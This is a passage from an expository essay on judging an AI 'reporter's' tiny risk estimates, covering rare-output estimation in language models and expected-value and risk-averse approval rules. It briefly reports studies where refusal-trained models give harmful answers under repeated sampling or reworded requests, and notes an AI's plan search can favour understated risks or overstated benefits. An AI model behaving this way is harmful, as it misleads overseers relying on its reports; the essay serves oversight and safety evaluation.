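Some ways of scoring forecasts also hide the error. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the forecast is 1 in a billion, the squared difference is about 1 in 100 million, which is too small to notice in an average. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a score that depends on the ratio instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. In this example, the penalty is about 100,000. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be only about 10. The heavier penalty for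 underestimates suits reports of catastrophic risk, but calculating it requires knowing the true probability.

Wu and Hilton could know the true probability because they studied something easy to repeat, the output of small language models. They chose a type of input, such as strings of random English words, and asked how often a model would predict a particular rare next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Then they gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few to estimate such small probabilities by simple counting.

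The methods that generally did best used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output common, then weights each result to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth as much. Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail. Both approaches beat simple counting.

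*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same small models again and found a pattern in the errors. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it returned an estimate of zero. The leading extrapolation method never returned zero but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare steps, was less biased on average but sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. Which method came out best depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. For a guardrail, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous of these errors because it implies that the plan carries no risk.

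Researchers have also measured rare behaviour in larger models:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it gave its single most likely answer. Over 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.
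- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second, distorted model. Their method pauses the model partway through many answers, copies the beginnings that seem to be heading for the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. Counting alone would need about a million answers to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000.
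- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the most dangerous one among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast of how likely that request was to produce harmful instructions came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was nonetheless a factor of about 50, so the misses were large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

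These results are encouraging for questions about what an AI will do, including how often a reporter gives a badly wrong answer to a given kind of question. They also show how large the errors can be even when researchers can rerun the test as often as they like. Researchers cannot sample global collapses, but a calculation could still produce a tiny probability by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in roughly this way, using a method that assumes certain confidence scores in a network follow a bell curve. The method came within 1% of exact answers on networks small enough to check, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not hold everywhere.

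### The wording of the question

People are no better at supplying the missing numbers from intuition. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute have found that people's stated probabilities of human extinction shift by orders of magnitude with the response format. Someone filling in a percentage may write 1% to mean "very unlikely", while someone completing "1 in ..." may write a million to mean the same thing. Values of h often have to come from this kind of judgment, and a tenfold change in h changed the average deaths from the collapse from 88 to about 810.

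AI systems may have a similar weakness. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request could change a model's probability of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They measured behaviour rather than stated beliefs, but their finding is a good reason to ask a reporter the same question in several forms. If the reporter gives 1 in a billion when asked for odds and 0.01% when asked for a percentage, people should not rely on either number until someone has explained the difference.

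### What to demand beside a tiny number

A reporter that gives a very small probability should also have to show how it got there, by listing the steps that must all go wrong, the probability of each given the ones before it, and the values of f and h. People can often check these separate numbers even when they can't check the final one. The list also shows where the analysis multiplies probabilities as if the failures were independent. Three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will all fail together 1 time in a billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 1,000 if the same drought disables all three. Ord and colleagues suggest also checking an analysis against smaller and more frequent disasters. If the reporter's model of the basin also predicts ordinary crop failures, a few seasons of records can show whether the model is accurate.

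The decomposition should include a backup argument. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, thinks regulators are right to like backup arguments that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Suppose a separate argument shows that even if the main analysis is wrong, the chance of collapse is at most 1 in a million, and people are 99% confident in it. If that argument fails too, the chance is 1 in 10,000. With f still at 1 in 1,000, the corrected probability falls from about 1 in 10 million to about 3 in a billion, a reduction that no improvement to the main analysis could achieve.

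Independent estimates help for the same reason, if they really are independent. Asking ten copies of the same model is close to asking once. Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using language models as the experts in a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates separately and then revise them over several rounds. This would be cheap and easy to repeat, but models trained on similar data could make the same mistake. The same paper recommends that both the developer's staff and outside challengers search for flaws. Ord and colleagues similarly want one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. Independent checks matter even more when an AI has searched many plans for the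 one with the lowest reported risk, because that search tends to favour plans whose reported risk is too low.

Finally, people should set a floor before they see the report and treat any lower figure as equal to it. The natural floor is f × h, using the reporter's checked record for f and the best available argument for h. For the collapse, the values used here give a floor between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. People could lower it after more clean checks or a good fallback argument, but not because the reporter gave a smaller number. The floor should apply only where someone can describe how the plan might cause the harm. Otherwise it would count against booking a flight as much as against changing the weather over 10 million people. Some approval rules would use the whole range instead of a single figure. Whether people may ignore a tiny probability once they trust it is a separate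 question.

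## The expected-value rule and its break-even probability

The expected-value rule is the most direct way to act on a probability once people are willing to use it. For a plan with one possible harm, they compare the probability of harm with a cut-off.

Let B be the gain if no harm occurs, L the loss if it does, and p the probability of harm. Both B and L are relative to the refusal baseline, so refusing is worth zero. The plan gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, which makes its expected value:

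(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + L), so people should approve the plan when:

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which the expected benefit equals the expected loss. This probability is close to B / L when the loss is far larger than the benefit. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, the probability of harm must be below about 1 in 1,000 for the plan to pass.

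For the weather programme, B is 200 lives. If famine were the only danger, the break-even probability would be 200/100,200, or about 1 in 500. For global collapse alone, it would be about 1 in 40 million. The reported probabilities of famine and global collapse are 20 and 25 times lower, respectively.

The right test is to divide each harm's probability by its break-even value, add the results, and approve the plan if the total is below 1. Checking each harm separately is not enough, because two harms at 90% of their break-even probabilities would together outweigh the plan's benefit. Here the expected harm from famine is about 5% of the benefit, and from collapse 4%. That leaves 91% of the 200 lives, or about 182, so the programme passes the test.

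### The same rule in medicine

A doctor faces the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, with no more tests to run. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's answer in *The threshold model revisited*. If B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). When the benefit is nine times the harm, this threshold is 10%. Equivalently, the probability that the patient is healthy must be below B/(B + H), which is 90% in this example.

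Doctors haven't used the model much because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues think double counting explains part of the gap. Some diagnoses, such as a new blood clot, are the same event that treatment should prevent, so the calculation counts that event both as a probability and as a harm. People could easily make a similar mistake with an AI's plan by using its average benefit for B, which should be the gain when nothing goes wrong. If the AI reports an average benefit of 182 lives, and that figure already accounts for 18 expected deaths, subtracting those deaths again counts them twice.

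The model also left out patients' own values. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold is 7.5%. Both are applying the rule correctly, and more medical evidence wouldn't make them agree.

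### How the correction changes the verdict

The figure of 182 lives is based on the assumption that the reporter's analysis is correct. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis of the collapse is flawed, the result also depends on how likely a collapse would be if the analysis were flawed.

| Chance of collapse if the analysis is flawed | Corrected probability of collapse | Expected value of the programme | Verdict |
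|---|---|---|---|
| No correction made | 1 in a billion | 182 lives saved | approve |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.1 in 100 million | 102 lives saved | approve |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 618 lives lost | refuse |

The verdict changes when the probability in the first column passes about 1 in 44,000. Even if the reporter had given the collapse no chance, the verdict would change at 1 in 42,000. So the decision depends on a number that nobody reported, and I doubt that anyone's judgment is fine enough to tell 1 in 30,000 from 1 in 60,000.

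Any rule that uses the probability of collapse has this same uncertainty, but the expected-value rule at least shows which number people need to argue about.

### Waiting to learn more

People can also put off the decision while they find out more. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added this option for doctors by deriving two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test and act on the result if the probability is in between. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment.

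Suppose people are sure that one of the table's two corrected rows for the weather programme is right, but don't know which. They could find out by studying the question for a year. If the programme then goes ahead, the delay will have lost a year of benefits, or 20 lives that would have been saved, while the risks stay the same. If the results lead them to refuse it, the delay will have done no harm.

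| Confidence in the lower risk | Approve now | Refuse now | Study for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 258 lives lost | 0 | 41 lives saved |
| 90% | 30 lives saved | 0 | 74 lives saved |
| 99% | 95 lives saved | 0 | 81 lives saved |

At 50% confidence, the study is equally likely to lead to refusal or to a programme worth 102 − 20 = 82 lives, so waiting has an expected value of 41 lives. Approving at once is the best choice only when confidence is above about 97%.

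In the middle row, approval has a positive expected value and is still a mistake, because waiting is worth more than twice as much. Investment theorists reached the same conclusion about spending that a firm cannot undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies their work to companies adopting AI, explains that such a commitment should generally need more than a positive net value. In a simpler example from Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), someone who has checked a revolver may say they know it is unloaded and still refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. Checking again is a very small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

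A study has value only if it could change the decision. If confidence starts at 50%, a study that is right 85% of the time is worthless, because the risk would be too high to approve the plan even after a favourable result. The study would have to be right about 89% of the time, which is hard to achieve in research into what happens if the best available analysis is wrong.

A small trial on one tributary might do better at revealing mistakes about rainfall and crops. But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* relays a warning that staged decisions count as real options only when the possible loss is bounded. A trial that could itself set off a collapse fails that condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause AI development for safety research, finds that pausing early protects more of what follows, but that the lessons lose value as systems change. A year spent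 checking today's reporter may therefore reveal little about its replacement.

### What the axioms support

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) sorts the arguments for the rule into those that start from axioms of rational choice and those that start from the results of following the rule over many decisions.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected *utility*, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is. The usual modern version has four axioms, which seem reasonable for small bets but are harder to accept when global collapse is a possible outcome.

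- **Completeness:** of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Officials comparing 200 lives with a 1 in 40 million chance of collapse may simply have no view. If raising the benefit to 210 lives leaves them just as stuck, they were not indifferent. They still have to approve or refuse, but having to choose doesn't give anyone a preference.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who can turn up an electric shock in 1,000 tiny steps. He is paid for each step and never feels enough difference to refuse, yet he would give back all the money to escape the final setting. People could accept a serious risk of collapse in the same way, which seems a good reason to keep this axiom.
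- **Continuity:** if saving 200 lives is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than a collapse, then some chance of collapse is small enough to accept for the 200 lives. Someone who would refuse at any probability rejects this. They would then have to refuse every plan with a describable route to disaster, however far-fetched, unless refusing carried a similar danger.
- **Independence:** if two gambles share a part, that part should not affect which one a person prefers. Someone who would give up more to cut the chance of collapse from 1 in a billion to zero than from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion violates this axiom. Many people would, and they don't seem obviously confused.

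Experiments since the 1950s have found that people violate the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases they are choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, because the remaining 89% gives the same result whichever option they choose. A defender of the axiom can call this pattern a mistake, while people who favor risk-averse rules consider it reasonable and weaken the axiom to allow it.

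*Rational decision making in medicine* notes that expected utility is the only known theory that satisfies all the axioms. Someone can accept all of them and still reject a break-even probability of 1 in 40 million, because the axioms require people to have some scale of utility but don't require that scale to count 8 billion deaths as exactly 8 billion times as bad as one. If people think a collapse is ten times worse than that, because it would also destroy everything later generations might have had, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 400 million. At that threshold, the programme still passes on the reported figures but fails on both of the corrected ones.

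### When there is no long run

The other argument is that following the rule leads to good results over time. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles is very likely to be close to their average expected value.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma thinks that is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once, always choosing the certain rescue looks hard to defend, because always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the certain rescues would save.

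Thoma concludes that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decision the AI is making. An AI that acts for an individual user may be cautious in a rare, high-stakes choice, as the user would be. An AI that carries out a designer's or regulator's policy over many cases should maximize expected value. People who write an approval rule for thousands of routine plans are in the designer's position, so the long-run argument for maximizing expected value is very strong for them.

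The same reasoning would apply to famine if enough river basins ran independent weather programmes. Ten thousand programmes would save about 2 million people and cause one famine on average, and it would take 20 famines to cancel the benefit. There is no such series for the collapse, because it would take 40 million successful programmes to make up for one collapse, and hardly anyone would be left to run them.

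One reply is that the gambles needn't be alike. People make many different risky decisions, and good luck in some can offset bad luck in others. This works only if no single loss is large enough to outweigh the rest, as the loss from a collapse would be. The gambles also have to be independent. If the reporter is wrong about the climate, its estimates for every basin will be off in the same direction, and running more programmes would add to the error instead of averaging it out.

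The rule may still be right for a single decision, but anyone who applies it to the collapse has to rely on the axioms, or on a basic conviction that equal chances of equal losses matter equally.

### Putting gains and losses on one scale

The rule is unusually easy to apply to the weather programme because the gains and losses are all counted in lives. A real plan would also affect incomes, wildlife and political freedom, and applying the rule would mean measuring all of these effects on one scale.

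The expected-value rule requires a numerical score for each outcome, because ranking the outcomes from worst to best doesn't always settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella scores 5 and walking dry without it scores 10, the walker should carry the umbrella, because its expected score is 5 and that of going without is 4. If the same outcomes score 2, 4 and 8, their order is unchanged, but the walker should leave the umbrella at home, because going without now has an expected score of 4.4 and carrying it has 4.

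Analysts often use money as the scale. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people who accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $400 imply that a life is worth $4 million. At that price, about $2.5 billion of extra harvests would be enough to get the weather programme approved even at the higher corrected probability of collapse. Many people would find that grotesque, and some philosophers argue that lives and money cannot be compared. Prices based on what people will pay also give the rich more influence, unless analysts adjust for income.

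Defenders reply that these prices only describe what a society spends, or should spend, to save a life, and that they help a fixed budget save more people. Leaving something out of the calculation also sets a price for it, of zero. In 1950 the RAND Corporation recommended a strategy that would have killed more aircrew than the US Air Force would accept, because its analysis had left out the crews' lives. I think this reply justifies stating the prices openly, but it gives no reason to trust any particular price. A sensible test is to apply the rule with several prices and see whether the decision changes.

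### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

The rule compares total expected deaths, regardless of how the risk is divided among people. Hansson's entry compares giving one person a 90% chance of being killed with giving each of 100 people a 1% chance. The first causes 0.9 deaths on average and the second causes 1, so someone following the rule would choose the first, which puts all the risk on one person.

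The weather programme benefits the average basin resident, who has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being saved by it and a 1 in a million chance of dying in the famine. The basin's residents could vote on the programme, but nobody has asked people in the rest of the world, who share the risk of collapse but not the benefit.

If everyone had a right not to face any risk from others, a single objector could stop the programme. The same objector could also stop their neighbours from driving, as Hansson points out, so the right must have exceptions. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone on Earth would have a 1 in 40 million chance of being saved by the programme and, on the reported figures, about a 1 in 440 million chance of being killed by it, so on Harsanyi's view they should agree to it. But real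 people know where they live, and Hansson doubts that the thought experiment helps with the risks they face.

Hansson prefers to allow a risk when it is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person exposed. For example, I am allowed to endanger you by driving because you are allowed to endanger me in the same way. Other regions might accept the programme on similar terms if they could run programmes of their own, or if the basin paid them. This seems a better answer than the veto or the imagined choice, but it depends on an agreement that the expected-value rule does not require. People can make that agreement a separate condition of approval.

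### When the benefit figure comes from the AI

A large enough benefit can justify almost any risk under this rule. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two bets on a coin toss. In one, you win 10 or lose 1, and in the other, you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so they are equally good under the rule.

When the loss is much larger than the gain, doubling B roughly doubles the acceptable probability of harm. If the AI claimed that the weather programme would save 2,000 people instead of 200, it would pass even at the higher corrected probability of collapse, with an expected net gain of nearly 1,200 lives. If the AI claimed that the programme would save 8 billion people, it would pass with almost a 50% chance of killing as many.

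Honest reporting of harm offers no protection if the system that proposed the plan also estimates its benefit. That estimate can be too high even if the system isn't lying. Suppose an AI considers ten plans that would each save 200 people, and its estimates are typically off by 100 in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to save about 350. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids this problem only by ignoring benefits altogether.

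One remedy is to ask the truthful reporter about the benefit too, and correct its answer for error, but people may never find out whether the answer was right. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease can reliably detect a change in risk only if it is about 10% or more. Several hundred thousand of the basin's 10 million people would die over ten years anyway, so 200 fewer deaths would be too small a change to detect in the records. A claim about a particular cause of death is easier to check. If floods normally kill 1,000 people in the basin every ten years, and the AI says the programme will prevent 200 of those deaths, a few decades of records from similar programmes could show whether such claims are accurate. Until the records support such claims, people can count only the part of the benefit that past results support, and see whether the plan still passes.

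## Risk-averse rules

Under the expected-value rule, the weather programme is exactly as good as saving 182 people for certain. Many people would prefer the certain 182, and some would settle for a certain 150, because the programme could also end in a famine or a global collapse. A risk-averse rule favours plans that protect against the worst results, even if their average result is lower. Someone has to decide how much lower the average can be.

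### Three attitudes with one name

Economists and philosophers use "risk aversion" for several attitudes that call for different treatment. Often it means only that each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Thoma gives the example of choosing between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. If the value of a sum of money is its square root, the certain £100 is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 8.66 on average. Someone who takes the £100 is still maximizing expected value, measured by what the money is worth to them.

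Diminishing value explains less caution than it seems to. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 no matter how rich they were. If diminishing value were their only reason, they would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, which is absurd. Diminishing value doesn't suit the weather programme either, since the 200th person saved matters as much as the first.

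People can value every life equally and still give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion, and the expected-value rule does not allow for it. *Ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities, is separate and belongs with precautionary rules.

### Why no utilities fit the Allais choices

The best-known evidence for pure risk aversion is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between money gambles in which most people violate the independence axiom.

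To see why expected utility cannot produce both of the usual answers, give winning nothing a utility of 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first preference, for a certain $1 million over the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, means:

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

The second, for a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million, means:

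0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1)

These contradict each other whatever the two utilities are, so no amount of diminishing value will help.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses: give up expected utility (as Buchak does), call the usual answers irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. As an example of the third response, someone who passes up a certain million and wins nothing may feel regret, which makes the outcome worse than winning nothing without having had that choice. This is plausible for prizes but doesn't help much with the weather programme, because an official's regret is trivial next to 100,000 deaths.

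### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2012) argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that anyone pursuing a goal must make three judgments: how much they value each outcome, how likely each action is to produce it, and how far to give up a chance of something excellent to guarantee something decent. Expected utility theory leaves the first two to the individual but allows only one answer to the third.

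Buchak's rule starts by ranking a plan's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best. The plan guarantees at least x₁. It also offers some chance, P₂, of getting at least x₂, and some chance, P₃, of getting at least x₃. The expected value is therefore:

x₁ + P₂ × (x₂ − x₁) + P₃ × (x₃ − x₂) + …

*Risk-weighted expected utility* replaces each of these chances with a weight, r(P):

x₁ + r(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

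The function r runs from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the risk-weighted value equals the expected value. If r(p) = p², which Buchak often uses as an example, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply it to a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. The expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, but the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so someone using this weighting would decline the bet. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that a square root has the opposite effect and represents risk-seeking.

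Squaring can also produce the usual Allais answers. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, discuss a version in which nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the certain million ranks higher. In the other choice, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so the 10% chance of $5 million ranks higher.

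For the weather programme, suppose r(p) = pᵏ, where a higher k means more caution. If a harm has a small probability q, the chance of avoiding it gets a weight of (1 − q)ᵏ, which is very close to 1 − kq. The harm therefore counts about k times as much as it does in the expected value. The famine and the collapse together reduce the expected value by about 18 lives, so the risk-weighted value is about 200 − 18k.

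The table shows the result for the reported figures and for the two earlier corrections, which use a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis of the collapse is flawed.

| k | Reported figures | Corrected, 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse if flawed | Corrected, 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 182 saved | 102 saved | 618 lost |
| 2 | 164 saved | 4 saved | 1,436 lost |
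| 5 | 110 saved | 290 lost | 3,890 lost |
| 12 | 16 lost | 976 lost | 9,616 lost |

People would refuse the programme on the reported figures only if k were above about 11. Someone that cautious would save one person for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving 2,000. A k of 2 is much easier to defend, but it affects the decision only when the case is already close, as in the middle column.

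One problem is that a power function treats all small probabilities of harm alike, regardless of how bad the harm is. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an alternative by Bottomley and Williamson, *weighted-linear utility*, which gives worse outcomes more extra weight. If the famine counts double and the collapse counts 25 times, they subtract 20 and 200 lives from the programme's total, and the programme fails even on the reported figures. The rule would barely affect everyday choices. But at such low probabilities, counting a collapse 25 times gives nearly the same answer as treating it as 25 times as bad, which the expected-value rule already allows.

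Buchak argues that giving the worst case extra weight is not pessimism, since the person's beliefs about what will happen stay the same. Similarly, correcting a reporter's probability for error changes the estimate, while using a k of 2 changes how much weight people give it. A reporter that doubled its probabilities to be safe would be presenting a value judgment as a fact, and people who then applied their own k of 2 would give the harm four times its original weight.

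### The average of the worst cases

Finance has a more direct way to focus on bad outcomes. *Value at risk* is the loss at the point where the worst cases begin, such as the worst 1%. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss across those cases. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) showed how to choose investments that minimize this average, and noted that the method also works outside finance. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to lists of separate scenarios, like the three outcomes of the weather programme.

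The two measures differ greatly here. The programme goes wrong only about 1 time in 10,000, so at the edge of the worst 1% it still saves 200 people, and value at risk shows no danger. The average over the worst 1% includes the disasters beyond that edge. Weighted by probability, famine contributes 10 deaths, collapse contributes 8, and the cases that go well contribute about 2 lives saved. Dividing the net loss of 16 by the probability of 0.01 gives an average loss of about 1,600 lives.

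A limit of 1,000 deaths on this average would block the programme, even though Buchak's rule with a k of 2 values it at 164 lives saved. The two rules are closely related. Averaging the worst 1% of cases multiplies small probabilities of harm by 100 and ignores the other 99% of cases. The choice of fraction therefore plays the same role as k and has a large effect on the result.

| Cases included | Average result |
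|---|---|
| All | 182 saved |
| Worst 10% | 20 saved |
| Worst 5% | 160 lost |
| Worst 1% | 1,600 lost |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 180,000 lost |
| Worst 1 in a million | 8.1 million lost |
| Worst 1 in a billion | 8 billion lost |

The average turns negative when the fraction falls below about 9%. Nothing about the programme determines which fraction to use. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that a very risk-averse AI agent might use the worst 5%. With that fraction, people would refuse the programme if they required the average to be no worse than refusing.

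A very small fraction, such as 1 in a billion, causes a different problem because only the collapse counts. Making the collapse ten times as likely would not change the average, and neither would removing the famine risk or saving a million people instead of 200. Smaller fractions also make the answer depend more on the figures that people have least reason to trust. Even at 1%, the higher correction for a flawed analysis raises the average loss from 1,600 lives to about 82,000.

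The fraction should therefore be larger than the disputed probabilities, but small enough to give the disasters real weight. People also need to choose it before they see the plan, because someone who chooses it afterwards can reach almost any verdict.

### Changing one's mind halfway

Both rules violate the independence axiom, as do the usual answers to the Allais paradox. Buchak defends such violations by arguing that people may reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, including its minimum and its spread. In the Allais paradox, one such feature is whether the gamble guarantees a million.

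A more practical objection is that people who follow such rules can make a plan and then reject it partway through. Suppose officials approve a plan only if the average outcome in its worst 10% of cases is better than refusing. The weather programme passes, with an average of 20 lives saved. Now suppose a free study will soon show that the risks of famine and collapse are either twice as high as reported or zero, with equal chances of each.

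After bad news, the worst 10% of cases would average 160 lives lost, and the officials would refuse. Judged before the study, however, approving whatever the study finds has the same overall risks as approving without a study, so it still scores 20. Approving only after good news scores zero, because the worst 10% of cases are all ones in which the officials refuse and nobody gains. By their own rule, the officials should prefer to approve regardless, but they know they will refuse if the news is bad, so they would do better to cancel the study. Buchak's rule gives the same reversal when k is 8. The expected-value rule approves the programme before the study and after either result.

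Officials can foresee this and commit themselves in advance. That restores consistency, but they would then have to run a programme that fails their own rule on the latest evidence. They could instead apply the rule afresh at each stage and accept that information will sometimes leave them with a lower score. This seems better for plans that could kill many people, because a rule that rewards officials for avoiding bad news is dangerous when those officials want approval. Either way, the rule must specify when to apply it.

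A risk-averse rule also has to specify how much of the world it covers. Thoma and Weisberg point out that Buchak's theory is meant for a person's whole situation, while the Allais examples treat each gamble in isolation. If we set those gambles within a whole life in one natural way, her model becomes risk-seeking. This objection applies less to the weather programme than to everyday bets, because a famine or a global collapse would be near the bottom of almost any ranking of the basin's possible futures and so would keep the extra weight the rule gives to the worst outcomes.

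### One user or many cases

Even if people agree to allow some risk aversion, they still need to know whose to use. In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Caution can look reasonable in one such case but wasteful over 100. She thinks caution is still permissible if the chance of saving three is only 34%, where the gamble saves barely more than one life on average.

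In Thoma's other main example, which is about imposing a risk, a self-driving car approaches somebody stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing causes 0.002, but Thoma expects that many people would have the car stay in its lane to rule out killing two people.

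Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying would kill about 300 people and always changing would kill about 200. Staying has only around a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250, and changing has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. A designer who sets the policy for every car would struggle to defend the extra 100 deaths from always staying.

The two examples do not reveal the same attitude, though. With the power weighting, anyone with a k above about 1.6 would choose the certain rescue, but they would still change lanes unless their k was above about 480, because both small probabilities get multiplied by nearly the same amount. Averaging the worst cases favours staying only if the fraction is below 0.2%. People who would stay may be giving extra weight to a crash with two victims, or they may think it worse to steer into a danger than to drive on, although Thoma asks readers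 to set such differences aside. Either way, a designer could not safely apply the attitude someone shows in the rescue case to the road.

Thoma sees arguments for letting an agent follow its user's attitude to risk. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, and letting each user decide avoids imposing one answer on all of them. It also seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cars. But the designer is deciding all the cases at once, and luck determines whether a particular user's car ever meets the stumbling pedestrian. Thoma thinks the right perspective, the user's or the designer's, may depend on the context.

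### When the cases are not independent

Her argument for neutrality relies on the cases being independent. If all 100 rescue gambles depend on the same fact, such as whether one traffic model is accurate, always gambling saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal chances. The chance of doing worse than the certain rescues rises from less than 0.5% to 50%, and the designer faces the same choice as in a single rescue, with 100 times as many lives at stake.

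This limitation is serious because designers are especially likely to face correlated risks. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated with one another, and give this as one reason the systems' effects on society have been hard to predict.

The argument also holds only if a failure in one case does not affect the next. If a failed gamble destroyed the rescue centre's only helicopter, no more rescues would be possible, and always gambling would save 3 people on average, compared with 100 for the certain rescues. Even a risk-neutral designer should then choose the certain rescues. It would be wrong to calculate the expected value of each rescue as though later rescues were guaranteed.

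A designer can match the attitude to risk to the type of loss, rather than choosing between one attitude for every agent and a separate one for every user. Where failures are independent and recoverable, expected value is the right guide to each case. Any extra weight should go on losses that many cases share, measured across all those cases together. If many river basins ran weather programmes, this would mean being nearly risk-neutral about famines with local causes and more cautious about a collapse, to which every programme would contribute.

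### What users and developers can claim

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. A *proxy* represents its user and should take risks as the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to get good results, and its developer either sets its attitude to risk or lets users choose from several settings, as a pension provider offers cautious and aggressive funds.

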